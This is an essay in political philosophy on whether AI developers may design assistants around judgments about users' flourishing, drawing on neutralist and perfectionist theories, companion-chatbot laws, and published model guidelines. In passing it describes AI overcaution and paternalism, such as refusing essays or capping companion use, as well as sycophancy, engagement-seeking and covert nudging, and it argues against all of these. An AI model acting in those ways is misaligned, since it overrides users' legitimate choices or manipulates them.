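Even an assistant that is open with the user shouldn't keep pressing. Schefczyk defends an argument from respect, on which interfering with someone's autonomous choice can be wrong even if it improves their life, and nagging comes close to interference. If the user replies that they have thought about it and like their evenings as they are, the assistant should drop the subject, and the developer shouldn't have it try again the following night.

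## Do arguments about states apply to AI companies?

Governments can tax and imprison people, while companies that train chatbots cannot. Much of the case for neutrality, including the arguments of Larmore and Gaus, depends on this coercive power. A developer that has its assistant mention a friend's birthday doesn't force anyone to do anything, so these arguments hardly apply to it.

Nussbaum and Quong object to institutions that insult some people by treating their lives, or their ability to run them, as inferior. This objection doesn't depend on the use of force, and a company can insult people in this way as easily as a government can. The insult may matter less coming from a company, because people don't need companies to confirm their standing as equal citizens.

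Users can also leave by deleting an app, which takes a minute, while a citizen who emigrates may lose a job, a home and most of their friends. People who keep using an assistant have therefore accepted its policy in a way that most citizens never accepted their country's laws. Their acceptance counts for less if they don't know what the policy is, or if an employer or university chose the assistant for them.

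A company also has some freedom to act on its own views about the good life. A restaurant owner who thinks that eating meat is a bad way to live may serve only vegetarian food. A state owes its citizens impartiality partly because it taxes them and demands their obedience, and a restaurant does neither. By the same reasoning, a developer may decline to make romantic chatbots because its staff think using them is a waste of time.

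But this difference also weakens the positive case for acting on such judgments. Tahzib's answer to Kramer's busybody comparison relies on the state's duty to help people live well, and a company doesn't obviously have any such duty. The company can reply that its users came to it for help, but the student asked only for help with an essay.

Companies also lack a mandate, since nobody elected them. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for AI that supports human flourishing, describes a "democratic deficit" in which a handful of scientists largely decide the values of the leading models. *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics* (Tasioulas, 2022) makes a similar complaint about corporate, bureaucratic and political elites who are largely insulated from democratic control.

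Some companies have consulted the public. Laukkonen and colleagues report that Anthropic and a non-profit, the Collective Intelligence Project, recruited a thousand demographically representative people to draft principles for a model. The model trained on those principles showed less social bias and did as well as before on standard tests. OpenAI surveyed more than a thousand people around the world and changed parts of its Model Spec where their views differed from its policy. It rejected some of their proposals, including custom political content and erotica, because it thought them too risky. OpenAI may have been right, but the people it surveyed can't dismiss it for repeatedly rejecting their proposals, as voters can dismiss a government.

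The number of people affected is another reason for caution. More than a billion people use standalone AI systems each month, according to Laukkonen and colleagues, and Google's AI search summaries alone reach over two billion in more than 200 nations. No government has that many citizens. A mistaken judgment built into such a product would harm people on the same scale, and a judgment that is uncontroversial in one country may be offensive in another. Companies also profit from use, which gives them a motive to believe that whatever keeps users talking is good for those users.

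A company needs less justification for a product decision than a state needs for a policy, because the company forces nobody to accept the result. But it has a weaker claim than an elected government to decide how people in general should live.

### Clubs, post offices and chatbots

On Chan's multicentred perfectionism, as de Araujo and colleagues explain, the state need not be the main promoter of good lives, and it complements the efforts of civil society. A choir or a church can encourage a way of life among people who have chosen to join. The state can help where such groups fall short. Wall gives the example of demanding abilities that a person can't afford to develop and that neither civil society nor business supports well enough. He also thinks the state can show children possibilities in art or sport that they might otherwise never discover.

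Neutralists object to state perfectionism because the state has coercive power, but they don't object to "social perfectionism", in which groups promote their own conceptions of the good within the group. If an AI company is another group of this kind, even a strict neutralist has no grounds to object when it designs its assistant around a view of the good life.

However, the largest companies are not much like clubs. People join a chess club because they like chess, they can usually vote for its committee, and the club leaves everyone else alone. The companion user downloaded an app to have someone to talk to, and didn't join a group meant to improve how its members spend their evenings. Ober and Tasioulas (2024), in *AI Ethics with Aristotle*, observe that large technology companies often exercise power through "what looks like a governance function", such as deciding which posts may stay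 on a social media platform. They conclude that democratic deliberation should extend to how these companies are run.

A general assistant may be more like a post office. People of every outlook rely on the post office for all sorts of purposes, and they would be outraged if it delayed love letters because its managers disapproved of affairs. But an assistant also writes the letters, so it has to choose a tone, decide what to mention and suggest one thing before another. It therefore can't be as indifferent to content as a post office.

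How much restraint is appropriate therefore depends on the product. A small firm that openly sells an assistant for Catholic families is close to being an association, and it may reasonably promote Catholic ideas of family life. A company whose assistant people use for work, school and medical questions should be more careful, especially if they would struggle to manage without it. The company could still act on Chan's widely shared judgments, such as that close relationships matter, but it would need a much better reason to act on a view that many of its users reject.

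### A wager on neutrality

Some neutralists worry less about disrespect than about what a government might do once it is allowed to promote the good. A modern state has a near-monopoly on force and a lot of money, and Rawls thought that only oppression could keep a whole society loyal to one comprehensive doctrine. Neutrality might make oppression less likely by removing one of the motives for it. Sher calls this idea "prophylactic neutrality", but points out that a neutral state could still oppress people in the name of prosperity or security.

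Sher replies that strong enough legal rights can protect citizens even if their government tries to promote the good instead of staying neutral. His example is the United States, where citizens have extensive legal rights and the government funds the arts, protects the environment and regulates public obscenity, all partly for the sake of ideals of the good.

In *Prophylactic Neutrality, Oppression, and the Reverse Pascal's Wager* (2012), published with Schefczyk's paper, Simon Clarke answers that those rights may be a form of neutrality. A country can be neutral at its core, for example in its constitution or its use of force, and perfectionist in other matters. Such a country couldn't establish an official religion, but it could let a town put a nativity scene in the square. If the United States is like this, its arts funding doesn't show that people are safe without neutrality, because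 neutrality at the core may be keeping them safe.

This is a fair reply to Sher's example, but it allows most of what moderate perfectionists want. Chan's perfectionism is mainly non-coercive, so almost all of it could fall outside a core defined by the use of force. Clarke accepts that perfectionists may be content with that.

Clarke's wager is aimed at governments that would let perfectionist reasons guide core decisions too. He argues that even a government acting on a true account of the good could be oppressive, because we don't know whether the truth about the good would justify oppression. If God exists and requires a certain kind of worship, any life without it would be badly impaired, and a government that acted on this truth might force people to attend services. But if there are many goods and autonomy is among the most important, a government that promoted them all would leave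 people free.

A perfectionist state is safe only if the truth about the good turns out to be gentle, whereas a neutral state doesn't act on the good and so is no more likely to oppress people if that truth is harsh. Clarke concludes that we should choose neutrality and give up the benefits of perfectionist policies. His argument resembles Blaise Pascal's wager, which advised people to believe in God because they would lose little if they were wrong and gain everything if they were right. Clarke's is a reverse wager because it keeps religion, along with other conceptions of the good, out of politics. It also avoids a well-known difficulty with Pascal's version, since people can't simply decide to believe in God but a society can decide to have neutral institutions.

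The wager leaves out what people would lose under a neutral state if the truth were harsh. In the worship example, compulsion seems justified only because worship matters so much, and a neutral state would leave many people without it. If their souls are at stake, this loss could be as great as any in Pascal's wager. Clarke recognises that a perfectionist might defend oppression on these grounds, and calls it a bold move. Most people would agree with him that nobody should be forced to attend church, but they are already confident of that and don't need a wager to persuade them.

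Clarke also argues that a perfectionist state must be more likely to oppress people because it can act on all of a neutral state's reasons and on others too. But some of the extra reasons count against oppression. A government that values autonomy as part of a good life has a reason to leave people alone that a government concerned only with growth and security may lack. Clarke considers this reply and answers that we can't be sure gentler values such as autonomy will prevail over the others. That is true, but the same uncertainty means we can't conclude that the extra reasons make oppression more likely.

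This weakness matters even more for companies. A developer that set aside all its judgments about the good would still want revenue, and it would have one less reason to let the companion user stop chatting and go to bed. The worst result of a company acting on such judgments is also much less serious than in Clarke's examples, since a company can make an assistant preachy or remove a character users love, but can't compel anyone to worship. However, Sher's defence of perfectionism assumed that people had strong legal rights against the institution promoting the good, whereas users mostly have terms of service that the company wrote and can usually change.

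### What could play the part of rights?

The citizens Sher has in mind are protected partly because they can hold their government to rules it can't change at will. Users of AI assistants would need comparable protections, and the obvious candidates are the ability to leave, to take their data with them, to get notice of rule changes and to appeal decisions.

Being able to leave an AI provider helps users only if another provider offers something different. Users are more likely to leave if they can take their data with them, such as the record of their conversations with an AI companion.

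Notice matters more with AI companies than with governments, because laws are normally published and a change in training may not be visible to users. If a developer decides to make its companion discourage long evenings of use, users can't object or leave in protest until they know about it. A short announcement before the change, with the reason for it, would let them do either. It would also discourage the developer from acting on judgments it would be embarrassed to defend.

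Appeals are most useful when a company makes a decision about a particular person. Suppose a developer limits the hours of users whom its software classes as emotionally dependent. The companion user might want to explain to a human that they have a job, see their friends and simply enjoy the conversations. Ober and Tasioulas propose a qualified human right to a human decision. It would bar AI systems from making some decisions and let people opt out of others or appeal against them. An appeal wouldn't help someone who objects to a policy for all users. They would need a say in the policy itself, as club members and citizens of a democracy have.

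These protections are weak if the company can withdraw them. Sher's argument works best for companies when somebody else enforces users' rights. Companies have an advantage over states here, because a government above them can enforce those rights. But once governments write rules for AI assistants, the original dispute about states returns. A law against a kind of chatbot carries fines, so Larmore's demand for reasons that everyone can share applies again.

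### Regulating for flourishing

The American journalist Ezra Klein has called for governments to regulate social media and AI companies with human flourishing in mind. His New York Times essay, *Pay Attention to How You Pay Attention*, draws on the philosopher Michael Sandel's defence of a politics that cultivates the character self-government requires. Klein thinks modern liberals are poorly equipped to deal with companies that control people's attention, because they want the government to let people pursue happiness as they see fit unless they harm others. He argues that without some view of flourishing, we can't judge whether a digital life is being helped or harmed. He wants to insulate children from digital temptations and make companies that shape attention more responsible and more liable for what goes wrong.

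*Ezra Klein, Self-Harm, and Liberal Perfectionism*, a reply on the political website Liberal Currents, denies that governments need a theory of flourishing to prevent people from harming themselves. Its writer isn't a neutralist either, and even maintains that all liberals between about 1776 and 1950 were perfectionists of some sort. But modern liberals other than libertarians accept compulsory seatbelts and motorcycle helmets, and a government that tries to reduce traffic deaths isn't taking sides between hedonism and the philosophy of Thomas Aquinas. Regulators need some standard of costs and benefits, but it can be much thinner than a theory of flourishing.

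The seatbelt example fits chatbots that encourage suicide or keep teenagers awake until four in the morning well, but it doesn't fit the contented companion user, who has suffered no harm comparable to a traffic accident. A regulator that counts this user's evenings with the chatbot as bad in themselves must believe that some other way of spending them would be better. Klein is right about cases like this one, but that doesn't show that a government should do anything about them.

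Liberal Currents makes a stronger objection to the means, arguing that the policies Klein considers, such as keeping children off social media, would involve near-constant monitoring of children and young adults, which would invade their privacy and invite abuse by the authorities. It also criticises Klein for not identifying a single well-documented pattern of harm, and for turning to restrictions before trying to work with schools, families and neighbourhoods. It doesn't oppose greater liability, and it recommends antitrust law and limits on campaign finance to curb the political power of large companies.

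A perfectionist could accept most of this. Liberal Currents mentions a 1938 American law that exempts some purchases by non-profit institutions from the rules on price discrimination, presumably because legislators thought non-commercial activities valuable. A government that wanted people to have worthwhile AI assistants could similarly make things easier for non-profit developers. That would be perfectionist if its purpose was to improve people's lives, but it wouldn't require anyone to monitor teenagers.

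### Ethical truth in politics

Tasioulas, an Oxford philosopher, gives a more theoretical defence of bringing judgments about the good life into politics. Rawls held that political justification shouldn't rest on beliefs about ethical truth, because people reasonably disagree about it. Tasioulas replies that how to respond to disagreement and what respect requires are themselves ethical questions, so politics can't avoid taking a stand on ethical truth.

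This reply is correct, but it doesn't establish perfectionism. Larmore could agree that politics depends on a moral truth about respect and still deny that it may depend on claims about friendship or art. Perfectionists need a further argument that governments should concern themselves with how well people live.

Following Aristotle, Ober and Tasioulas hold that human beings are by nature social, rational and communicative, and can flourish only in communities. They conclude that a political community exists to provide the conditions for each of its members to flourish, and that a state that was neutral about flourishing would fail to serve its purpose. They also firmly support liberal democracy. In their view, virtue has to be freely chosen, so coercion can do little to produce it, and there are many goods, so a research scientist and a care worker can both live well.

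Tasioulas gives participation a larger role than Wall and Raz do. He contrasts his approach, which he calls humanistic ethics, with the view that the right thing to do is whatever best satisfies people's preferences, a view he thinks is popular among AI scientists. A government could in principle satisfy people by putting a happiness drug in the water supply, but he thinks this would leave out the most important part of well-being, successfully engaging in worthwhile activities. He also cares about how institutions reach their decisions. He thinks that even if a robot judge gave fairer sentences, something of value might be lost, because citizens owe one another judgments from people who can be held to account.

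Even if a perfectionist developer worked out how its users would best spend their evenings and steered them all towards it, the users would have had no part in the decision. Ober and Tasioulas think that democratic participation can make a decision legitimate even when a better one was available, so a flawed rule made by an elected legislature may have more authority than a wiser one made by an AI company.

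Their view would also permit laws that go beyond preventing harm. They consider safety too narrow a basis for regulating AI. They think AI systems should be intelligent tools and "not colleagues", a phrase they take from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, and they add that AI systems should not be friends or lovers either. A legislature that agreed could discourage AI companions even if the companions made nobody ill.

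### What companion laws are for

The first American laws on AI companions are much more cautious than that. New York's law, in effect since November 2025, requires companies to have a procedure for responding when users express suicidal thoughts. Companies must also tell users that they aren't talking to a human at the start of a conversation, though no more than once a day, and at least every three hours if it continues. California's law, in effect since January 2026, also requires a procedure for preventing suicide and self-harm, and companies must disclose that a chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person might be misled. When companies know a user is a minor, they must also give a reminder at least every three hours to take a break, and take steps to keep sexually explicit material from that user.

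Nearly all of this concerns harm or deception, and people with very different conceptions of the good can support it. The reminder to take a break is harder to classify. A legislator might vote for it because long sessions damage sleep, which is a neutral reason, or because playing outdoors is a better way for children to spend their time, which is not. But the reminder applies only to minors, and almost everyone thinks a government may sometimes override their judgment. Under New York's law, the companion user would be told again around bedtime that the character isn't human, but neither law would require anyone to suggest a better way to spend the evening.

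China has gone further. In December 2025 its internet regulator published draft rules for chatbots that imitate human personalities. The draft would have required companies to remind users of any age to pause after two hours of continuous use, and would have forbidden them to design chatbots with the goal of replacing social interaction. Protecting people from addiction prevents harm, but protecting social interaction from a substitute that some adults prefer comes closer to promoting a better life, unless the regulator's reason was that isolation makes people ill.

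Chinese law requires generative AI to align with "core socialist values" set by the Communist Party, as Laukkonen and colleagues note. This is closer to what Chan calls extreme perfectionism, because it openly starts from an official doctrine. Much of its purpose may be political control, which is another reason not to treat it as a fair example of what moderate perfectionists want.

### Many centres

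Laukkonen and colleagues, who include researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic writing in a personal capacity, do not want governments or a few laboratories to decide what flourishing is. They propose polycentric governance, which means many overlapping centres of authority. They argue that knowledge of what makes lives go well is scattered among people and places, and that any central attempt to define the good life will end in paternalism or authoritarianism. This seems too strong, since governments have run public libraries for generations without becoming authoritarian. The argument is more persuasive when applied to one company writing a single policy for people in 200 nations.

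In their scheme, developers would supply capable models that are easy to steer, and other organisations would sell or give away sets of values to add to them. A parent might buy a homeschooling package from an educational charity. An online community could set the personality and limits of the assistants in its own space, much as volunteer moderators do on Reddit. Local groups and professional bodies could write down their norms as modules, and members who disagreed could take a copy and leave. Governments would define broad outcomes and license private regulators to check whether companies achieve them.

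This is close to Chan's multicentred perfectionism, with the developer's role much reduced. It also responds better to Clarke's worry than neutrality does. If many groups promote different ideas of the good and people can move between them, a mistaken or domineering group does limited damage, and the others can still do some good. The companion user could choose a module that encourages nights out or one that never mentions them.

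However, the proposal leaves some power with central authorities. Governments that define flourishing as an outcome for regulators to enforce would be making the judgments that neutralists object to. A market also rewards what people will buy, so the most popular module might be the most flattering one. A child whose parents choose the homeschooling package has no way to leave it.

Developers would also keep a good deal of influence. Modules can adjust a model the developer has already trained, but only as far as the developer allows. Many people would probably never look for a module and would use the assistant as it came, so the company would still have to decide what it does when a user mentions that they have nobody else to talk to.

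## What would an assistant policy built on judgments about the good contain?

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published instructions that cover lonely users and already depend on judgments about what is good for people. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) asks Claude to give weight to a user's "long-term flourishing" as well as their immediate wants. It says Claude shouldn't flatter people or encourage more engagement or reliance than is in their genuine interest. Claude should be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, someone we go back to because the friendship does us good and not out of compulsion.

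On this account, it is acceptable for people to rely on Claude in ways they would "endorse on reflection." Someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, so Claude should just supply it. The student who outsources every essay would probably pass this test, because they know what they are giving up and prefer the band. The companion user might pass it too. But when people rely on Claude for emotional support, Claude should also show that it cares about their having other good sources of support. The constitution doesn't make this depend on whether they have asked for more friends.

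A desire theorist could accept the reflection test, but other passages go further. Claude may draw on humanity's "accumulated wisdom" about being a good presence in someone's life to avoid imposing its own idea of what is good for each person. According to Askell and colleagues, people often see flattery and fostering isolation as corrosive, moralising as disrespectful, and honesty, genuine connection and support for a person's growth as care. This comes close to Mang's requirement that judgments be convincing and widely accepted.

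Anthropic thinks these judgments are widely accepted. Amanda Askell told Axios, for *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026), that there is "a kind of shared ethics across people and cultures", and that people like others to look out for them without being paternalistic. Lawfare, a legal and policy site, argues that the constitution is aggressively Western because it makes the autonomous individual the basic unit of moral concern. Both may be right about different judgments. Hardly anyone wants to be manipulated, but families differ over what counts as paternalism. When a mother keeps asking her grown son why he lives alone, some families see interference and others see affection.

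Anthropic also prefers trained judgment to fixed rules in most cases. Askell and colleagues worry that a model trained always to recommend professional help in emotional conversations might learn to care more about protecting itself than about the person. They accept that judgment is less predictable than rules. This unpredictability is a bigger problem for a perfectionist policy than for most others, because users can look up a rule and object to it, but they can't easily foresee when an assistant will decide to mention their friends.

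### OpenAI's rules and features

OpenAI relies more on explicit rules. In September 2025 it added a section to its Model Spec called "No other objectives", which it says commits the company to optimising answers for the user's benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". A neutralist can welcome this commitment, but someone still has to decide when time on the site is beneficial. If the user's own judgment settles that, the companion user's three hours count as beneficial.

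OpenAI's section on real-world ties applies even when someone sees the assistant as a companion, and its examples cover emotional closeness, relationship advice and loneliness. The section is one of OpenAI's hard rules, which OpenAI elsewhere describes as mostly prohibitions on contributing to catastrophe or physical harm, breaking the law, or undermining the order of priority among instructions. A rule that protects a contented adult's friendships doesn't seem to fit with these, unless the reason for it is health.

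OpenAI describes the problem in terms of health. According to Search Engine Journal, it defines emotional reliance as signs of unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT that could replace real-world support or interfere with daily life. The companion user's daily life is in order, so the definition applies only if their attachment is "unhealthy" and could replace other support. OpenAI changed ChatGPT's default model in October 2025 and reported 65% to 80% fewer responses that fell short of the behaviour it wanted. These figures show that the model follows OpenAI's standard more closely, but not whether the standard is right for this user.

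OpenAI is much less protective on other subjects. If someone asks for help with a business plan for a tobacco company, OpenAI wants the model to write the plan, and it counts a reply that opens with ethical questions as a violation. Smoking will probably do people more harm than a few hours of chat. OpenAI might defend the difference by saying that it is responsible for attachments to its own product in a way that it isn't for cigarettes, and this defence doesn't require a view about the good life.

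It is more directive with teenagers. Its principles for users under 18, added in December 2025, include a commitment to encourage offline relationships, and in August 2026 it clarified which kinds of relational interaction are appropriate for teens. Most neutralists would accept this because they allow institutions to guide the young.

Product features can promote the same goods. In July 2025, OpenAI launched a study mode for ChatGPT that guides students with questions and hints instead of giving them the answer. Students can switch it off at any time. Study mode is a valuable option in Sher's sense. In August 2025, OpenAI added reminders to take a break during long sessions. Neither feature is necessarily perfectionist, since a developer could offer both simply because some students want to learn and some users want help keeping track of time. The developer would need a further reason to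 switch study mode on for students who had never asked for it.

### Positive alignment

Laukkonen and colleagues want developers to make flourishing an explicit aim of training. They call most existing alignment work "negative alignment" because it tries to stop models from doing harm. They compare it to twentieth-century psychology, which studied mental illness extensively before it paid much attention to what makes a life go well. A model can pass every safety check and still be sycophantic or distracting. On their account, safety training steers a model away from dangerous behaviour but leaves it with a wide range of behaviour that is merely "not-unsafe", whereas positive alignment would also steer it towards supporting flourishing.

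Laukkonen and colleagues suggest changes at every stage of training. Developers could filter the text a model learns from and show it the more valuable parts more often. They could also collect values from communities and test models for the good they do as well as the harm they avoid. The usual method of training on people's ratings of answers favours no particular values in principle, but people don't always prefer what helps them flourish. Written constitutions and character training already exist and could teach virtues as easily as prohibitions. Laukkonen and colleagues also predict that models trained this way will be less sycophantic in the first place. They base this prediction on an analogy with positive psychology, which has reduced psychiatric symptoms in some studies, so it remains a hypothesis about AI.

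The paper acknowledges that this could become paternalistic. It distinguishes "consented guidance", in which users authorise a system to help them act on their own higher-order goals, from "technocratic imposition", in which somebody else defines or enforces those goals. Some people may want an assistant that just follows instructions, and others may choose one that supports their long-term development.

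If users define flourishing for themselves, the policy may no longer be perfectionist. Suppose the companion user writes that they want calm evenings and a job done well, and the assistant helps them have both. The developer hasn't acted on any judgment about the good, so a neutralist could build the same product. But Laukkonen and colleagues also reject the relativist view that an assistant should satisfy preferences whether or not they are appropriate. If the assistant keeps mentioning the climbing club on the grounds that calm evenings aren't an appropriate goal, the user no longer defines flourishing.

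A developer might let users define flourishing because it thinks directing one's own life is part of living well. That reason is perfectionist, like Mill's reason for the harm principle, although the assistant might behave exactly like a neutral one. Guidance given with users' consent avoids perfectionism only for those who give instructions, because the developer chooses the default for everyone else.

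### Present and aspirational values

Even people who do give instructions may change their minds. In *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, Lang (2025) imagines a personalised AI adviser that tries to help people live better by their own standards. It keeps one model of the user as they are and another of who they would like to be, and gives the advice most likely to narrow the gap. A user staying with a generous host asks whether to eat the meat dish on the table. The adviser's records describe the user as a lapsed vegetarian who hopes to give up meat again, so it advises against eating the dish. The user replies that this isn't who they are.

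When a user disavows a value they seemed to hold, the adviser may have misunderstood them, their values may have changed, or they may still hold the value and be making excuses. Always accepting the user's latest statement would indulge excuses, but always holding to the original values would obstruct real change. Lang calls this the Anchoring Problem. He notes that a user who says they "never" held a value is probably correcting a misunderstanding, and one who says they "no longer" hold it has probably changed, but neither clue helps if the user is insincere or mistaken.

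Lang's solution is "co-reasoning". By default, the adviser supports the values that the user has endorsed after deliberation. If the user disowns one of these values, the adviser asks why and points out any conflict with what the user has said or done before. An abrupt and poorly explained change needs a better justification than a small one. Lang concedes that such an adviser can't be neutral about everything, since it needs some theory of how values change and what weakness of will is. Any such theory involves controversial claims about people, but these don't imply that any way of life is better than another.

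Suppose the companion user asked in January for help with seeing friends more often, and says in March that they have stopped caring about it. A good friend would probably ask what had happened. But on Lang's proposal the adviser may refuse to revise its picture of the user until they give an adequate reason, and until then it would keep advising them based on a goal they say they no longer have. Nobody should have to justify to an assistant a change of mind about how they spend their evenings. The assistant can ask once, mention the January request, and then accept the answer. The answer will sometimes be an excuse, but the user can bring the subject up again.

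### A test for flourishing

A developer that wants to train for flourishing needs a way to measure it. *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (Hilliard, Jagadeesh and colleagues, 2025) offers a test called the Flourishing AI Benchmark. Gloo, an American technology company that serves churches, directed the work. The test covers seven dimensions: character, close relationships, happiness, meaning, health, finances and faith. More than three-quarters of its 1,229 questions, such as those from a personal finance quiz, have a fixed answer. The rest ask for advice, for example on how to tell whether you are isolating yourself too much.

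Other language models, which play experts in each dimension, grade the advice on 25 yes-or-no questions. An answer that promotes harmful behaviour loses 100 points, and a refusal without a reason loses 3. The remaining weights are positive and add up to 30.25 points. Twelve of those points depend on how fully the answer reflects the principles of the dimension in question. An answer also earns 1 point for strongly encouraging the user to act on those principles, 1 for acknowledging diverse values, and 0.25 for being concise. No question rewards an assistant for finding out what the user wants from life. The formula divides the total by 32.5, so on the published weights a perfect answer would score about 93 out of 100.

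The developers tested 28 models from 2025 and earlier. OpenAI's o3 scored highest, with 72, followed by Gemini 2.5 Flash with 68 and Grok 3 with 67. None reached the target of 90, which Hilliard and colleagues call somewhat arbitrary. Models averaged 81 on finances but only 35 on faith. The overall score is the geometric mean of the seven dimension scores, so one low score pulls the total down further than it would in an ordinary average. Without the faith dimension, o3's total would rise from 72 to about 78.

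Five of the dimensions come from the Harvard epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele, who chose them because nearly everyone wants them and people seek each for its own sake. This resembles Sher's search for near-universal goals. VanderWeele regarded religious community as a pathway to flourishing rather than one of its main components. Hilliard and colleagues added faith partly because research by the Barna Group, which studies faith and culture, found that people connected to a church tend to flourish more broadly. But if churchgoing makes people happier and improves their friendships, the other dimensions already count those benefits. Counting faith separately requires believing that it is good in itself, which many reasonable people do not believe.

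The geometric mean adds the assumption that strength in one dimension can't make up for weakness in another. That may be sensible for an assistant, whose users have many different needs. Many of the faith questions come from people who already care about religion, such as someone who feels lost on their spiritual path, and an assistant can help them without taking a view on whether God exists. But the assumption is implausible as a description of a good life, since a happy atheist with close friends and absorbing work would score lower for lacking faith. Chan would exclude the faith dimension if it depended on a religious doctrine, and Wall would object to ranking religious lives above secular ones if reason can't support that ranking.

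There are also practical reasons not to train on this score. One of the judges, GPT-4o mini, answered only 6% of the test's fixed-answer character questions correctly, while guessing among the four options would get about 25% right. The unusual format may have confused the model, but it is still an odd choice of judge. The developers hadn't yet compared the judges with human experts, and they accept that only a long study of users could show whether the advice helps anyone flourish.

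### A short moderate policy

A developer could instead start from a few specific judgments and say openly what it does with each. The draft below covers the companion user and the student. It assumes that both are adults and that the university permits AI-written essays.

| Clause | Judgment | Means | Notice | Opt-out | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Friends.** When a user mentions a friend or a plan to meet people, the assistant takes an interest and may ask about it once more on a later day. | Close relationships are good for most people, if not all. | Valuable option | A message at sign-up explains the practice and the reason for it. | The user tells the assistant to stop, or changes a setting. | 1 June 2027 |
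| **Hours.** After a month that averages over two hours a day, the companion shows the user the total and asks whether they are happy with it. | Choosing deliberately how to spend one's time is good for most people, if not all. | Valuable option | The message states what triggered it. | One answer ends the matter for a year, and a setting ends it for good. | 1 June 2027 |
| **Essays.** When a student requests a finished essay, the assistant first asks what they want to argue and offers to work on it with them. | Knowledge and practice in reasoning are good for most people, if not all. | Valuable option | The assistant gives its reason along with the question. | The student repeats the request and gets the essay. The assistant doesn't ask again on that course. | 1 July 2027 |
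| **Tutoring.** Work on a student's own drafts doesn't count towards their usage limit. | The same as for essays | Incentive | The price list states the exemption and the reason for it. | Students can ignore the offer and keep their normal allowance. | 1 December 2027 |

The draft uses only two of Sher's four means, leaving out threats and non-rational shaping, such as making replies gradually duller. The boundary between the means it uses and those it leaves out isn't perfectly clear, because a question about a friend works partly by bringing the friend to mind at a certain moment, whatever the reasons for seeing them, and the essay question takes the student a few seconds. Whether such small influences amount to manipulation depends on how defaults and suggestions work, but telling people about them and offering an easy opt-out at least lets people discount them.

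Each clause would lapse on its review date unless the developer published a reason for renewing it. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) promises continuous updates in response to feedback, and the company announced four between September 2025 and August 2026. Fixed review dates would still help, because a company can revise a document often without ever reconsidering the clause that annoys people. The essay clause would come up for review in July, when students have finished a year's work and can say whether the question helped.

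The tutoring clause is the hardest to defend to people who gain nothing from it. The companion user's subscription would help pay for students' tutoring, much as John's taxes paid for museums he never visited in Mang's example, though the companion user, unlike John, can cancel. The essay clause is open to Quong's complaint that it implies a low opinion of how students manage their lives. But the assistant asks every student the same question, so the question implies nothing about any particular student. The assistant also asks for an argument to work with rather than an excuse, which avoids the fault in OpenAI's tobacco example, where the model demands an ethical justification before it will help.

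The draft doesn't claim that AI companionship is worthless or that hard work is always better than ease, because neither judgment would meet Chan's and Mang's conditions.

### Neutral and heavy-handed alternatives

A neutral policy would offer the tutor and the record of hours to anyone who looked for them, but wouldn't promote either on the grounds that learning or deliberate living is good. Its assistant would respond warmly when the companion user mentioned a friend, since that is ordinary conversation, but wouldn't bring the friend up later to encourage the user to see them more. The assistant would write the student's essay at the first request. It could still ask about the argument if most students wanted it to, or if it needed the answer to write a decent essay.

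A heavy-handed policy would start from the judgments that the moderate draft avoids. It might close the companion after an hour each evening, refuse to write coursework, suspend students who kept asking, and make the character's replies less expressive without telling anyone or offering an opt-out. These measures rely on threats and non-rational shaping. If the developer were wrong about companionship, the user's only recourse would be to leave.

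The three policies would lead to the same behavior in most conversations. An assistant under any of them would fix a bug, suggest a recipe and give the same facts about a medicine. If the companion user talked about suicide, it would respond to the danger and point to people who could help. It would not pretend to be human when sincerely asked, beg a user not to log off, or tell a user that their friends didn't care about them. It could refuse to write the essay if the university banned AI-written work, and it would help either user cut down if they asked.

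The moderate and neutral assistants differ mainly in who raises a subject first. Once the companion user has said they like their evenings as they are, or the student has asked for the essay a second time, both assistants respond the same way, and only the heavy-handed one keeps pressing.

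## Can defaults, framing and suggestions promote the good without manipulation?

A developer that rules out threats and secret changes still has to decide what its assistant does by default, which ideas it lists first, and whether it asks about a friend the user hasn't mentioned today. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron argued in 1989 that an institution can manipulate people without coercing them. In a passage quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he says that "messing with the options that one faces" and changing the payoffs can count as manipulation. He adds that doing so on purpose is insulting, because it treats people as unable to decide "on the merits of the case".

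The moderate policy exempts students' own drafts from the usage limit. Writing the essay teaches the student as much as before, but the student now has a reason to write it that has nothing to do with learning. Waldron's complaint is that the developer has distorted the decision by attaching a reward to one option.

Quong makes the objection more exact by using a definition from the American philosopher Robert Nozick, as Billingham (2017) explains in *Liberal Perfectionism and Quong's Internal Conception of Political Liberalism*. On this definition, you manipulate someone if you deliberately change their situation to get them to make a choice they wouldn't otherwise have made, and they would have preferred the situation as it was. Opera subsidies seem to fit, because the government taxes people to make opera cheaper when most of them would rather have kept the money and spent it as they liked.

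Billingham points out that this assumes people were entitled to the money. Raz thinks we owe one another an adequate range of valuable options. If we do, a tax that pays for those options collects only what we already owe, and the subsidy isn't manipulative. But this defence fails if people would have had enough options without the subsidy.

The exemption for students' drafts passes Nozick's test if it takes nothing away from students, since none of them would prefer to be without it. If the developer offsets it by cutting everyone's ordinary allowance, students who liked the old allowance have a complaint. The developer can't easily give them Raz's answer, because it isn't clear that a company has any duty to supply people with valuable options.

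### Is deliberate influence worse than accidental influence?

Sher replies that no government can avoid providing incentives or shaping preferences in ways that bypass reasoning. Building a motorway, for example, makes it cheaper to live in the suburbs, even if no minister has a view about suburban life. Sher concludes that a government doesn't reduce autonomy any further simply by producing such effects on purpose.

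Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, uses a similar argument to defend nudges, which change how a choice is presented without removing any options. He thinks objecting to nudging in general is pointless because every form has some default and every menu has some order. In *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, Koralus (2025) replies that psychologists have to work hard to find differences in wording that reliably change what people choose, and that some of these effects shrink as people gain experience. For many choices, a wide range of presentations would lead to similar results. Koralus also compares the claim that "choice architecture" is inevitable to the claim that urban planning is inevitable because people live in cities, when many old cities grew gradually without an overall plan.

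The comparison with old cities doesn't suit AI assistants very well. A developer rates sample replies, writes standing instructions and tests the result before release, so most of an assistant's behavior is planned. Training also has unintended effects, but a developer that discovers one and leaves it in place has chosen to keep it. Sher's premise is therefore more secure for assistants than for governments.

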